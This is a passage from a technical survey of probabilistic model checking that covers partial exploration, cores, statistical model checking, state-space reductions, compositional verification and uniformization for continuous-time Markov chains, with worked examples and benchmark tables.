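Every later simulation takes the same route, and the tool stops after the seventeenth without ever entering the repair procedure. This omission has little effect on the result. The value of $s_0$ would be 0.75 if the value of $r$ were 0, and only $1.25 \cdot 10^{-7}$ higher if it were 1, because a run visits $s_1$ 1.25 times on average.

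With $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, the tool could not skip $r$. Once the gap at $s_0$ fell below $5 \cdot 10^{-7}$, the product for $s_0$ would be smaller than that for $r$, and the simulations would start to explore the repair procedure.

The rule for choosing successors has a large effect on speed. Brázdil and colleagues tested three rules: drawing a successor according to its probability, taking the one with the largest gap, and taking all successors in turn. The largest-gap rule ignores the probabilities, so in the example it would select $r$ over $s_0$ once the gap at $s_0$ fell below 1. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019), in *Of Cores*, got the best results by drawing successors at random, with weights that combine the probability and the upper bound.

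A user who also wants a policy has to derive it from the lower bounds. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) shows that choosing the actions with the highest upper bounds can fail badly. Suppose one action reaches the target with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a dead end. A second action returns to the same state with probability 0.5000005 and otherwise ends in the dead end. After one update of each, the actions' upper bounds are 0.5 and 0.5000005, and the tool stops because the gap between the state's upper and lower bounds is below $10^{-6}$. The second action has the higher upper bound, but a policy that always takes it never reaches the target.

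### Getting out of end components

If the machine can wait in $s_0$, the upper bound of $s_0$ stays at 1, as it does in interval iteration, and simulations that follow the highest upper bound get stuck there. Collapsing all maximal end components in advance would solve this but requires the whole model.

The 2014 version looks for end components while it explores. When a simulation has run for a certain number of steps without ending, the tool builds a small model from the states explored so far and their unexplored successors, each with only a self-loop. It computes the maximal end components of this model and keeps those that contain only explored states. These are also end components of the full model, because the small model includes every action of each explored state and all the successors of those actions.

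The tool merges each of these end components into one state, as in the MEC quotient, keeps the bounds of the actions that lead out, and starts a new simulation. In the six-state example from the section on end components, it can merge $t_1$ and $t_2$ before it has seen goal or fail. It may have to merge the resulting state again if further exploration shows that this state belongs to a larger end component.

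Sound and optimistic value iteration do not combine well with this approach. Sound value iteration needs to update all states together, and optimistic value iteration has no upper bounds to guide the simulations until it guesses them (Brázdil et al., 2024).

### Known and unknown probabilities

If the tool is given the transition probabilities, its bounds always enclose the value, even though it chooses the simulated runs at random. The randomness affects only how long the computation takes. The tool stops with probability 1 as long as it keeps returning to the initial state, to every action that repeatedly has the highest upper bound, and to every successor of those actions. If it takes successors in turn instead of at random, it is certain to stop. In the worst case, it explores the whole model before stopping.

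The guarantee is weaker if the tool can only learn about the system by running it. The tool can reset the system, observe the current state, choose an available action and observe the next state. It is also given an upper limit on the number of actions and a lower limit on the transition probabilities. It replaces the Bellman update with an average of the sampled successors' bounds over many uses of an action, and changes the action's bound only if the average clearly differs from it. An unlucky sample can produce a wrong bound, so the result is only "probably approximately correct": with probability at least $1-\delta$, the tool stops with bounds that enclose the value and differ by less than $\varepsilon$.

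This guarantee is extremely expensive. In the 2024 version, the tool has to use an action

$$\bar m = \left\lceil \frac{1}{2\bar\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{8\bar\xi}{\delta} \right\rceil \quad\text{times, with}\quad \bar\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon\, p_{\min}^{|S|}}{6\,|S|},$$

before it may try to change one of the action's bounds. Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $p_{\min}$ is the smallest transition probability when actions are chosen uniformly at random, and $\bar\xi$ limits the number of attempted changes. The original running example has four states and $p_{\min} = 0.15$. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the formula gives about 290 trillion uses of an action per attempt.

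Brázdil and colleagues describe their bounds as impractical and mostly of theoretical value. They wanted to prove that such a guarantee is possible without estimating the individual transition probabilities. Methods that estimate them put an interval around each probability and solve the resulting interval MDP, which takes more memory but converges faster. The 2014 proof for this setting applied a statistical bound for independent variables to dependent ones, an error that the 2024 account corrects.

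### Cores

Bounded real-time dynamic programming explores the states relevant to one query. Křetínský and Meggendorfer define $\varepsilon$-cores, which can be used for all queries. An $\varepsilon$-core is a set of states that a run from the initial state leaves with probability less than $\varepsilon$ under every policy. In the example with the repair procedure, $s_0$, $s_1$, goal and fail form a $10^{-6}$-core because the maximum probability of ever reaching $r$ is $1.25 \cdot 10^{-7}$.

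For any set of targets, the maximum reachability probability inside an $\varepsilon$-core is less than $\varepsilon$ below the true one, because a run that reaches the target either stays in the core or leaves it, which happens with probability less than $\varepsilon$. Conversely, if a set is not an $\varepsilon$-core, taking the states outside it as the target gives an error of at least $\varepsilon$. A single query can still need fewer states than a core, because the tool may be able to rule out an action without exploring the states it leads to.

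To build a core, the tool runs similar simulations but keeps only an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unexplored state. It stops when this bound falls below $\varepsilon$ at the initial state. The resulting core is usually not the smallest. Deciding whether a model has a core of a given size is NP-complete, even for models without cycles.

A core must contain every maximal end component that some policy reaches with probability at least $\varepsilon$, because the policy can then go on to visit all of the component's states. The model of a protocol that restarts forever is often a single end component, in which case its only core is the full model.

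For such systems, Křetínský and Meggendorfer use a step-bounded core, a set of states that a run leaves within $n$ steps with probability less than $\varepsilon$. The tool can then calculate how fast the probability of leaving grows over longer periods. For a model of the cell cycle with 431,101 states, they built a 200-step core of 7,769 states with $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$. Building the core and using it to bound the probability of an event within 1,000 steps took 3 seconds, compared with 62 seconds for the full model, and the bounds were accurate.

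### Measured savings and losses

In 2014, Brázdil and colleagues compared their method with PRISM's sparse engine on four families of models. The table gives the total time in seconds for the largest instances, with one column for each successor rule.

| Model | States | PRISM | By probability | Largest gap | In turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf (choosing a network address) | 5,477,150 | 303.8 | 71.5 | 3.89 | 3.73 |
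| Wireless network | 5,007,548 | 82.9 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| FireWire | 19,213,802 | 245.4 | 9.29 | 7.90 | 7.39 |
| mer, $q = 0.9999$ | 26,583,064 | 246.6 | 10.9 | 2.84 | 6.79 |
| mer, $q = 0.0001$ | 26,583,064 | 250.7 | 67.3 | 2.41 | 4.42 |

On average, the method visited about a thousandth of the states. The two rows for mer differ in only one probability. Changing it made the first rule six times slower, because its simulations then rarely reached some states crucial for convergence.

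The method performed best on every instance, but four families are a small sample. Křetínský and Meggendorfer got more mixed results when they built cores with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and limits of 15 minutes and 8 GB of memory. Their flight model has a large recovery procedure for a computer error that occurs with probability $10^{-10}$ per flight.

| Model | Full model | Core | 100-step core |
|---|---|---|---|
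| Zeroconf | 4.7 million states, 120 s | 766 states, 1 s | 1,192 states, 1 s |
| File transfer, up to 1,000 retries | 261,323 states, 8 s | 1,437 states, 1 s | 1,336 states, under 1 s |
| Flight, one way | out of memory | 6 states, under 1 s | 6 states, under 1 s |
| Flight, repeated round trips | out of memory | out of time | 32 states, under 1 s |
| Wireless network | 345,000 states, 8 s | 345,000 states, 74 s | 35,998 states, 46 s |
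| Cell cycle | 2.3 million states, 118 s | out of time | 36,613 states, 13 s |

Raising the number of retries in the file-transfer model from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the number of states by almost 90, but the core stays at about 1,440 states. In the airplane model, however, the computer error eventually occurs with probability 1 if the plane keeps flying, so the core has to include states of the recovery procedure. The simulations almost never reach that procedure, so the tool runs out of time.

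The tool found no core of the wireless network smaller than the full model, and searching for one took nine times as long as building the full model. In 2014, a query on a wireless network with the same number of states took half a second, so answering it evidently required exploring far less than a core.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer then tried 215 instances from PRISM's benchmark suite. With the weighted rule, the search for a core failed on 42% of them although PRISM could build the full model. On another 7%, the search succeeded but PRISM could not build the full model. Where both succeeded, the core contained 75% of the states on average. Many of these models describe protocols that repeat forever. In others, the probabilities are large and most of the states arise because a policy can freely choose the order in which parallel processes run. They expect better results on models with hardware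 failures, sensor noise or transmission errors.

The current implementation of these ideas is the Partial Exploration Tool, PET. *Playing Games with your PET* (Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2024) presents its second version, which reads PRISM models and also handles stochastic games. It offers both partial and complete exploration but has no other settings, because even expert users often did not know how to choose them. On MDPs it was about as fast as the first version, although its algorithm is more general. On games it outperformed PRISM-games and Tempest, two tools that give no guarantee and returned some wrong results. The 2024 account by Brázdil and colleagues adds no experiments but summarizes evaluations of PET, which found it faster by orders of magnitude on several families of models, while on others it had to explore practically the whole state space.

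Partial exploration is worth trying if many of the model's states are reachable only through improbable events, whatever the policy, and if runs end or at least settle in a small part of the model. This holds even when the full model is far too large to build.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking also simulates runs, but it uses them as a random sample. It generates $n$ independent runs of a Markov chain, counts how many satisfy the requirement, and reports their share $\hat p$ as an estimate of the true probability $p$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

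$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \;\le\; 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For this to be at most $\delta$, we need

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

An error of 0.01 with 99% confidence means $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, so $n \ge 5.298/0.0002$, or about 26,500 runs. Raising the confidence to 99.9% requires about 38,000 runs, while halving the error requires four times as many runs.

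The number of states does not appear in the formula. The simulator stores only the current state, so it can handle models far too large for any of the engines described so far. Under the policy "always $a$", a run of the original running example takes 3.04 steps on average, and the whole sample takes about 80,000 steps. But each run has to end or reach a point where the simulator can determine the outcome. This is easy if the requirement has a deadline and harder otherwise.

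Sampling works poorly for rare events. If a failure has probability $10^{-7}$, a sample of 26,500 runs has about a 0.3% chance of containing one. The estimate will almost certainly be 0, which is within 0.01 of the truth but is little use for judging safety. To show with 99% confidence that the probability is below $10^{-7}$, we need about 46 million runs without a failure, since $(1-10^{-7})^n$ must fall to 0.01. Estimating the probability to within 10% of its value takes over six billion runs. Importance sampling reduces these numbers by simulating a changed model in which failures are more common and correcting the result, but finding a suitable change requires knowledge of the model.

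Partial exploration can do much better here. Suppose the machine can catch fire only during the repair procedure. The tool can prove that the probability of a fire is at most $1.25 \cdot 10^{-7}$ without simulating one, because its upper bound treats every unexplored state as certain to lead to a fire. This bound is enough to show that the machine meets a requirement of at most $10^{-6}$.

Nondeterministic choices are the other obstacle, because a simulator needs a policy before it can generate a run, and the formula then applies only to that policy. PRISM's simulator picks actions uniformly at random. In the running example, this policy fails with probability 0.41, and more runs only estimate that value more precisely. The maximum over all policies is 0.5.

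Some tools draw many policies at random and simulate each one, or first use learning to find a good policy. Brázdil and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that such methods yield only a lower bound on the maximum probability, and that the quality of this bound depends heavily on the model. For example, a model with thirty states and two actions in each has $2^{30}$ memoryless deterministic policies. If exactly one of them is dangerous, a thousand random draws have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. A safety claim needs an upper bound, which simulation can provide only if the simulated policies cover every choice that matters.

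## Reducing or splitting the model

Partial exploration saves work only if runs rarely enter most of the model. Otherwise, a tool can merge states that behave alike, or divide the model into components and solve them separately.

### Bisimulation and symmetry

Probabilistic bisimulation groups states that can match each other's moves. It is the coarsest grouping in which any two states $s$ and $t$ of the same class meet two conditions:

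- Both are targets, or neither is.
- For every action of $s$, some action of $t$ leads to each class with the same probability.

For expected rewards, the two states must also have the same reward. Merging each class into a single state gives a smaller model with the same reachability probabilities. The probability of reaching a target within a deadline also stays the same, because merged states match each other step by step.

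The usual algorithm, partition refinement, starts by dividing the states into two blocks, one for the targets and one for all other states. For each state and action, it adds up the probabilities of moving into each block, and it splits any block whose states give different totals. It repeats this until no block splits.

This example uses the workshop from the section on decision diagrams, now with three machines. At each step, one machine, chosen at random, switches from idle to busy or from busy to idle. The target is the state in which all three are busy.

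| Round | Reason for the split | Blocks, by number of busy machines |
|---|---|---|
| start | target or not | {3}, {0, 1, 2} |
| 1 | only states with two busy machines can enter {3}, with probability 1/3 | {3}, {2}, {0, 1} |
| 2 | states with one busy machine enter {2} with probability 2/3, the idle state with 0 | {3}, {2}, {1}, {0} |
| 3 | none | unchanged |

The eight states reduce to four, one for each possible number of busy machines. The expected numbers of steps to the target then satisfy three equations, $e_0 = 1 + e_1$, $e_1 = 1 + \tfrac23 e_2 + \tfrac13 e_0$ and $e_2 = 1 + \tfrac23 e_1$, whose solution is $e_0 = 10$, $e_1 = 9$ and $e_2 = 7$. With $n$ machines, $2^n$ states become $n+1$, so 20 machines need 21 states instead of 1,048,576.

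This works only if the machines are exactly alike. In the earlier two-machine example with unequal selection probabilities, no two states have the same expected number of steps, so no two are bisimilar.

Partition refinement also needs the full model before it can start reducing. Symmetry reduction avoids this when the components are interchangeable. Whenever the search finds a state, it sorts the components' local states and stores only the sorted version. For 20 identical components with ten local states each, this reduces $10^{20}$ combinations to about ten million. A modeller can get the same effect by writing a model that only counts the components in each local state.

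### Essential states and partial orders

Suppose a process tosses a coin in state $u$ to move to $v_1$ or $v_2$, then moves to $w$ in either case. If the process can reach the target only through $w$, all four states have the same reachability probability. Bisimulation can merge only $v_1$ and $v_2$, because $u$ is one step further from the target. The essential-states reduction keeps only $w$.

In this reduction, every state dominates itself, and a state $t$ also dominates $s$ if $t$ dominates every possible successor of $s$ under every action. A state is essential if no other state dominates it. From any other state, a run is certain to reach an essential state within a fixed number of steps. The reduction changes how many steps a run takes, so it does not suit queries with deadlines.

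The never-worse relation is a more powerful method that compares states using only the model's graph. It generalizes both the essential-states reduction and the collapsing of end components, but computing it in full is coNP-complete. Hartmanns and colleagues know of no model checker that does so.

Partial-order reduction removes redundant orderings of independent steps. If ten modules each have one private step, the model contains $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of finished and unfinished modules, and fixing the order of the steps reduces these to 11.

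Dropping orders is riskier when the model has probabilities. Suppose one module tosses a coin, another chooses heads or tails, and the goal is for the two to match. If the toss comes first, a policy can always choose the matching side. If the reduction keeps only the order in which the choice comes first, the maximum probability of a match drops from 1 to 0.5. Probabilistic versions of the method therefore impose stricter conditions on which orders a tool may drop. Prototypes achieved large reductions on some models, but no widely used probabilistic model checker offers the method.

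Hartmanns and colleagues measured two of these reductions on their 80 benchmark instances. Bisimulation, which Storm computed with decision diagrams, took more time than it saved on almost every instance. But at least one algorithm could already solve each instance within two minutes, so bisimulation had little time to save. It may still save time overall if the user checks many properties of the same model. The essential-states reduction in mcsta made value iteration much faster on many instances, although with it mcsta solved one fewer instance within the time limit.

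### Merging states that differ

Abstraction merges states even if they behave differently, and gives bounds instead of the exact value. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a version that turns the merged model into a game. When a run enters a block of merged states, player 1 picks which of the original states the run is in. Player 2 then picks an action, as the policy does in the original model.

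If we merge $s_0$ and $s_1$ of the running example into a block $B$, the game has these moves:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Next |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $a$ | $B$ with 1 |
| $s_0$ | $b$ | goal with 0.5, fail with 0.5 |
| $s_1$ | the only action | goal with 0.6, $B$ with 0.2, fail with 0.2 |

If player 1 helps player 2 to reach goal, it always picks $s_1$, and the probability is 0.75. If player 1 works against player 2, it always picks $s_0$, and player 2's best reply is $b$, which gives 0.5. The maximum probability of reaching goal from either original state therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.75.

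The gap arises because player 1 chooses differently in the two cases, so the tool splits $B$ at that choice and solves the new game. The split restores the original model in this small example, but with a large model the tool can leave most blocks merged and stop once the bounds are close enough.

Earlier abstractions gave both kinds of choice to a single player. In the example, they would return only the upper bound of 0.75, without showing how far it might be from the true value. Researchers have applied the game version to probabilistic programs and real-time models, and a later section uses a related idea for continuous states.

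### Solving components separately

A tool can solve part of a Markov chain separately and replace that part with the result. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (Hartmanns and Modderman, 2026) replaces the paths through a chosen set of states with direct transitions from the set's entrances to its exits. Under the policy "always $a$", the set $\{s_0, s_1\}$ becomes a transition to goal with probability 0.75 and one to fail with probability 0.25. Each transition has a reward of 85/28, the average number of steps in the runs it replaces.

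In an MDP, these numbers depend on the policy, and the best policy inside a component depends on what lies beyond its exits. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a component with two exits and two policies. The "worth" of an exit is the probability of reaching the final target from it.

| Policy | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Result if exits are worth 0.8 and 0.3 | Result if exits are worth 0.2 and 0.7 |
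|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| second | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

A tool that solves the component first has to keep both policies. More generally, it keeps the Pareto curve, which contains every combination of exit probabilities where raising one lowers another.

*Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) approximates these curves. A string diagram describes how components connect, one after another or side by side. For each entrance of a component, the method assigns weights to the exits and finds the policy with the highest weighted sum of exit probabilities. The policy's exit probabilities give one achievable point, and its weighted sum is a limit that no policy can exceed. Repeating this with different weights encloses the curve between the achievable points and the limits.

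The tool then replaces the component with a tiny MDP that has one action per point, each leading directly from the entrance to the exits. It connects these MDPs and solves the combined model twice, using the achievable points for a lower bound and the corners of the outer limits for an upper bound.

The experiments used grids and chains of rooms, with limits of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory. The last two columns show times for different precisions of the curves.

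| Model | States | Whole model at once | Curves to $10^{-2}$ | Curves to $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way grid, 250 × 250 large rooms | 660 million | out of memory | 58 s | 141 s |
| One-way grid, 100 × 100 dice games | 54 million | 170 s | 5 s | 7 s |
| Chain of 2,000 large rooms | 21 million | 258 s | 11 s | 22 s |
| Two-way grid, 200 × 200 small rooms | 3.4 million | 145 s | out of time | out of time |

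Much of the gain comes from repetition, because the tool analyses each kind of room only once and the largest grid has 62,500 rooms of only 14 kinds. A 10 × 10 grid with the same kinds of room took 14 seconds, or about a second per kind. At that rate, analysing 62,500 different rooms would take about 17 hours.

The reported error for the largest grid is below $10^{-22}$, probably because the chance of getting through about 500 rooms is that small. On a 250 × 250 grid of dice games, curves with precision $10^{-2}$ gave an error of 1, so the result put no useful bound on the probability. A precision of $10^{-4}$ reduced the error to 0.0007.

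Loops between components can magnify errors. Suppose a component sends a run back to its predecessor with probability 0.99, the predecessor always returns it, and the tool's bounds on the probability of moving on to the target are 0.001 and 0.009. The total probability of reaching the target is then between $0.001/0.01 = 0.1$ and $0.009/0.01 = 0.9$, so the loop increases the uncertainty from 0.008 to 0.8.

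### Computing only the trade-offs that matter

With Pareto caching, the tool instead uses the rest of the model to estimate the value of each exit from a component, and treats these estimates as weights. It solves the component only for those weights and updates the estimates as the results change. It stores each result in case similar weights come up again.

In the two-exit example, suppose the tool has already found the optimal values 0.54 for weights (0.8, 0.3) and 0.53 for (0.2, 0.7), and now needs the value for (0.75, 0.3). The second policy achieves $0.75 \cdot 0.6 + 0.3 \cdot 0.2 = 0.51$. Given the two stored optimal values, and because the exit probabilities sum to at most 1, no policy can exceed 0.516. If the gap between 0.51 and 0.516 is small enough, the tool does not have to solve the component again.

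One variant solved a one-way grid of 660 million states in 273 seconds. The method that computes whole curves ran out of memory on this grid, although it had succeeded on a grid of the same size in its own paper. Solving the whole model took 126 seconds on the two-way grid with 3.4 million states. The new method took 187 seconds there when it reused results only for identical weights, and timed out with Pareto caching.

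Reading an upper bound from the cache requires solving a small linear program exactly, and approximate answers can slow convergence. On a smaller two-way grid, Pareto caching increased the number of component queries from 206 to 1,500. The cache answered 66% of these, but the tool still solved components more often than without caching. Watanabe and colleagues prove that the result is within the requested error if the method stops, but not that it always stops. Connecting components can create end components that span several of them, which are hard to detect without building the whole model.

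A related method uses weights to check requirements about several kinds of failure, without splitting the model. A robot might have separate limits for collisions, falls and lost connections, or one limit on a weighted total. Watanabe and Unno (2026) start with a region that contains every possible combination of failure probabilities. They repeatedly choose weights, compute the maximum weighted total, and remove the combinations that exceed it. The system is shown to be safe once every remaining combination meets the requirement.

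Their rule picks the weights by finding the point of the region furthest from the safe combinations. Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026), in *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, instead measure how many times larger the safe region would have to be to include the point. On 12 safe models with four to ten kinds of failure, the old rule proved 10 safe and took 3,317 seconds in total, most of it spent choosing weights. The new rule proved all 12 safe in 105 seconds. Two methods that approximate the whole trade-off curve without using the requirement proved only 5 and 9 of the models safe.

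### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The components of a string diagram run one at a time. When components run at the same time, their state counts multiply, so two components with 10,000 states each can form a model with 100 million states. Assume-guarantee reasoning checks such components separately.

Suppose a controller depends on a power supply. After an outage, the controller loses data with probability at most 0.1 and then stops. The proof has two steps:

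1. Check the power supply alone, and show that it avoids an outage with probability at least 0.99 under every policy.
2. Check the controller alone, and show that it keeps its data with probability at least 0.999 whenever the first statement holds.

The two steps together prove that the combined system keeps its data with probability at least 0.999. In the second step, the tool lets the controller's policy trigger an outage at any moment, but considers only policies that do so with probability at most 0.01. The probability of losing data is then at most $0.01 \cdot 0.1 = 0.001$. Without the assumption, the policy could always trigger an outage, and the guaranteed probability of keeping the data would drop to 0.9. The second step involves two probabilities at once, so it needs the same multi-objective methods as Pareto curves.

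If the power supply also depends on the controller, a circular version of the rule adds a step. The analyst first proves a simpler property of the controller alone, uses it to prove the assumption about the power supply, and then proves the final guarantee. Finding a useful assumption is the hard part. If the second step fails, the system may still be safe, because a stronger assumption might have been enough.

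### Counting entrances and exits

Splitting a model avoids state explosion only if the components have few entrances and exits. A large room in the grid experiments has about 10,600 states. In a one-way grid, an inner room has two entrances and two exits, so the tool needs two curves in two dimensions. In a two-way grid, an inner room has four of each, so the tool needs four surfaces in four dimensions.

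Approximating a smoothly curved surface for $x$ exits to within an error of $\eta$ takes roughly $\eta^{-(x-1)/2}$ points. For $\eta = 10^{-4}$, that is 100 points for two exits, 10,000 for three and a million for four. Real curves often have few corners and so need fewer points. The 14 kinds of room in the one-way grid needed only 155 in total. But Watanabe and colleagues found that components with more than three exits were already difficult.

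Suppose we split the model of the workshop with 20 machines into the states where the first machine is idle and those where it is busy. Each half has 524,288 states. From each state, the next step may select the first machine and move the run to the other half, so each half has 524,288 entrances and as many exits. Replacing the halves with direct transitions from entrances to exits removes no states and increases the number of transitions from 21 million to about 550 billion, because a run that enters a half can leave it through any exit.

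Assume-guarantee reasoning has the same weakness. The assumption about the power supply can be short if the controller reacts only to a single event, such as an outage. If the controller reacted to every detail of the power supply's state, the assumption would have to be almost as detailed as the power supply's model.

A densely coupled model may still have other structure that allows a reduction. For example, bisimulation reduces the workshop model to 21 states if all the machines are alike. If their selection probabilities differ, neither bisimulation nor this split helps, but merging similar states may still give useful bounds.

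## Continuous-time Markov chains

All the models so far measure time in steps, so a deadline is a number of steps. This is awkward for a pump that can break at any moment, or for molecules that react after random delays. A continuous-time Markov chain gives every transition a random delay, which can be any positive real number.

### Rates and races

A continuous-time Markov chain has a set of states and a rate matrix $R$. If $R(s,s')$ is positive, the chain can move from $s$ to $s'$. The delay follows an exponential distribution, so this transition is ready within $t$ time units with probability $1-e^{-R(s,s')\,t}$. The average delay is $1/R(s,s')$.

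When several transitions leave a state, the one with the shortest delay determines the next state. The sum of their rates is the exit rate $E(s)$. The chain stays in $s$ for $1/E(s)$ time units on average, and then moves to $s'$ with probability $R(s,s')/E(s)$. These probabilities form the embedded chain, a discrete-time Markov chain that keeps the order of the states but ignores the delays. In the following model, a newly delivered pump first goes through acceptance tests:

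| From | To | Rate per year | Probability in the embedded chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| new | working | 9 | 0.75 |
| new | unusable | 3 | 0.25 |
| working | broken | 0.5 | 1 |
| broken | working | 4.5 | 1 |

The tests take a month on average, since the exit rate of state "new" is 12 per year. The probability of ever reaching a state depends only on the embedded chain, so the discrete-time solvers from earlier sections can compute it.

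Exponential delays are memoryless, so if a pump's time to failure is exponential, a pump that has worked for ten years is as likely to survive the next year as a new one. To model wear, the user can divide a pump's life into several phases, each with its own rate, but this adds states to the model.

In the PRISM language, a CTMC model file starts with `ctmc`, and the numbers in front of the updates are rates. If two commands are available in the same state, they race, so overlapping guards do not create a nondeterministic choice as they would in an MDP.

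### Deadlines and long-run probabilities in CSL

CSL (continuous stochastic logic) changes PCTL in two ways. The time bound in $\phi_1\,U^{\le t}\,\phi_2$ can be any non-negative real number, and a new operator $S_{\bowtie p}[\phi]$ puts a bound on the long-run probability of being in a state that satisfies $\phi$. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Advances and Challenges of Probabilistic Model Checking*, give an example of each:

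- $P_{=?}[F^{\le 1.5}\,\text{fail}_A]$ is the probability that component A fails within 1.5 hours.
- $S_{=?}[\neg\text{fail}_A \wedge \neg\text{fail}_B]$ is the long-run probability that components A and B are both operational.

Users can also nest the operators. For example, the PRISM manual includes a query for the probability that a system takes more than two hours to reach a state from which at least five servers are running over 90% of the time in the long run.

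### Uniformization

To answer a query with a deadline, the tool needs the probability of being in each state at time $t$. Let $Q$ be the matrix of rates between different states, with $-E(s)$ on the diagonal. If the row vector $\pi(t)$ holds these probabilities, then $\pi'(t) = \pi(t)\,Q$, so $\pi(t) = \pi(0)\,e^{Qt}$.

Uniformization computes this matrix exponential from a discrete-time chain. Choose a rate $q$ at least as large as every exit rate, and let

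$$P = I + Q/q.$$

From state $s$, this chain moves to $s'$ with probability $R(s,s')/q$ and stays where it is with probability $1-E(s)/q$. Since $Q = q(P-I)$,

$$e^{Qt} = e^{-qt}\,e^{qtP} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} e^{-qt}\,\frac{(qt)^k}{k!}\,P^k.$$

We can picture a clock that ticks at random moments, $q$ times per time unit on average. The number of ticks up to time $t$ has a Poisson distribution with mean $qt$, and its probabilities are the weights in the sum. At each tick, the chain takes one step according to $P$. In a state with a low exit rate, this step usually leads back to the same state.

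Summing the powers of $Q$ directly can produce rounding errors far larger than the result. For a failure rate of 1 and $t = 40$, the terms in the series for $e^{-40}$ alternate in sign and grow to about $10^{16}$, and they should cancel to leave $4\cdot 10^{-18}$. In 16-digit arithmetic, the rounding errors are around 1. According to lecture slides from PRISM (2011), $P$ is numerically more stable because its entries lie between 0 and 1 and its rows sum to 1.

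Suppose a pump starts in the working state, and we want the probability that it runs for two years without a breakdown. Repairs do not matter here, so two states are enough, with a failure rate of 0.5 per year. With $q = 1$, the pump survives each tick with probability 0.5, and the mean number of ticks over the two years is 2.

| Ticks | Poisson weight | Survival after that many ticks | Product | Sum so far |
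|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13534 | 1 | 0.13534 | 0.13534 |
| 1 | 0.27067 | 0.5 | 0.13534 | 0.27067 |
| 2 | 0.27067 | 0.25 | 0.06767 | 0.33834 |
| 3 | 0.18045 | 0.125 | 0.02256 | 0.36089 |
| 4 | 0.09022 | 0.0625 | 0.00564 | 0.36653 |
| 5 | 0.03609 | 0.03125 | 0.00113 | 0.36766 |

The exact probability is $e^{-0.5\cdot 2} = e^{-1} \approx 0.36788$.

The first six weights add up to 0.9834. Because every omitted term is a weight times a probability, the omitted terms add up to at most $1 - 0.9834 = 0.0166$. The true error is 0.0002. The bound is loose because it replaces every omitted survival probability with 1. The pump survives six ticks with probability at most $1/64$, and survival can only become less likely with each further tick, so we could divide the bound by 64 and get 0.00026.

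The advantage of the general bound is that the tool can calculate it in advance from $qt$ alone. The user specifies an allowed error and the tool calculates how many terms it needs so, as with a step bound in PCTL, it needs no convergence test.

### From "until" to a probability at time t

To check $\phi_1\,U^{\le t}\,\phi_2$, the tool first makes the $\phi_2$ states absorbing by removing all their outgoing transitions. As for PCTL, it does the same to the states that satisfy neither $\phi_1$ nor $\phi_2$. A run of the changed chain is then in a $\phi_2$ state at time $t$ exactly when the original run satisfies the formula, so one uniformization is enough to compute the probability.

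This step changes the result considerably. A pump that starts in the working state breaks within two years with probability $1 - 0.368 = 0.632$. The probability that it is broken at the two-year mark is only 0.1, because most pumps that broke have been repaired by then.

Finding the probability of reaching certain states within a time window that starts after time zero takes two computations. For example, to find the probability that a system is operational at some point during its second hour, the tool first computes the original chain's state distribution after one hour. It then makes the operational states absorbing and, starting from that distribution, computes the changed chain's distribution after another hour.

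The tool can multiply a row vector by $P$ to compute the probability of each state at time $t$ from one initial state. It can also multiply $P$ by a column vector with a 1 for each target to compute the probability of success from every initial state. Nested formulas need the second method because the tool must determine which states satisfy the inner formula.

The rates are often estimates. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, use the fact that multiplying all rates by $c$ has the same effect as extending the deadline from $t$ to $ct$. For example, if the pump's true failure rate is 10% higher than assumed, its probability of breaking within two years is what the assumed rate gives for 2.2 years, or 0.667.

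### Computing the weights and stopping early

The first Poisson weight is $e^{-qt}$. When $qt$ exceeds about 745, this weight is too small for an ordinary floating-point number and becomes 0, and so does every later weight calculated from it. Fox and Glynn's 1988 method starts at the peak of the distribution, near $k = qt$, and gives that term an arbitrary positive weight. It multiplies the $k$th weight by $qt/(k+1)$ to get the next one and by $k/(qt)$ to get the previous one. Once the weights in both directions are negligible, it divides all the computed weights by their sum.

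For $qt = 1{,}000$, the terms from about 850 to 1,160 account for all but a millionth of the total weight. The tool still has to multiply by $P$ 850 times to reach these terms, but it doesn't have to add up the earlier results.

Steady-state detection can avoid many of the multiplications. If the vector of probabilities has stopped changing, the tool assigns all the remaining weight to the current vector and stops. For the working and broken states of the pump, $q = 5$ gives

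$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.9 & 0.1\end{pmatrix},$$

so the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 after the first tick and never change again. For a period of a hundred years, this saves more than 500 multiplications. The choice of $q$ matters here. If both rates were 1 and $q$ were 1 too, the chain would switch states at every tick and never settle, but any larger $q$ would prevent this.

Steady-state detection can stop too early for the same reason as plain value iteration. Suppose a device fails at a rate of 0.0005 per hour, and a fast process elsewhere in the model requires $q = 1{,}000$. The device then fails at each tick with probability $5\cdot 10^{-7}$. The true probability of failure within 10,000 hours is 0.993. A detector with an absolute tolerance of $10^{-6}$ stops after one tick and returns $5\cdot 10^{-7}$. With a relative tolerance of $10^{-6}$, it stops after about 811,000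 of the ten million ticks and returns 0.333.

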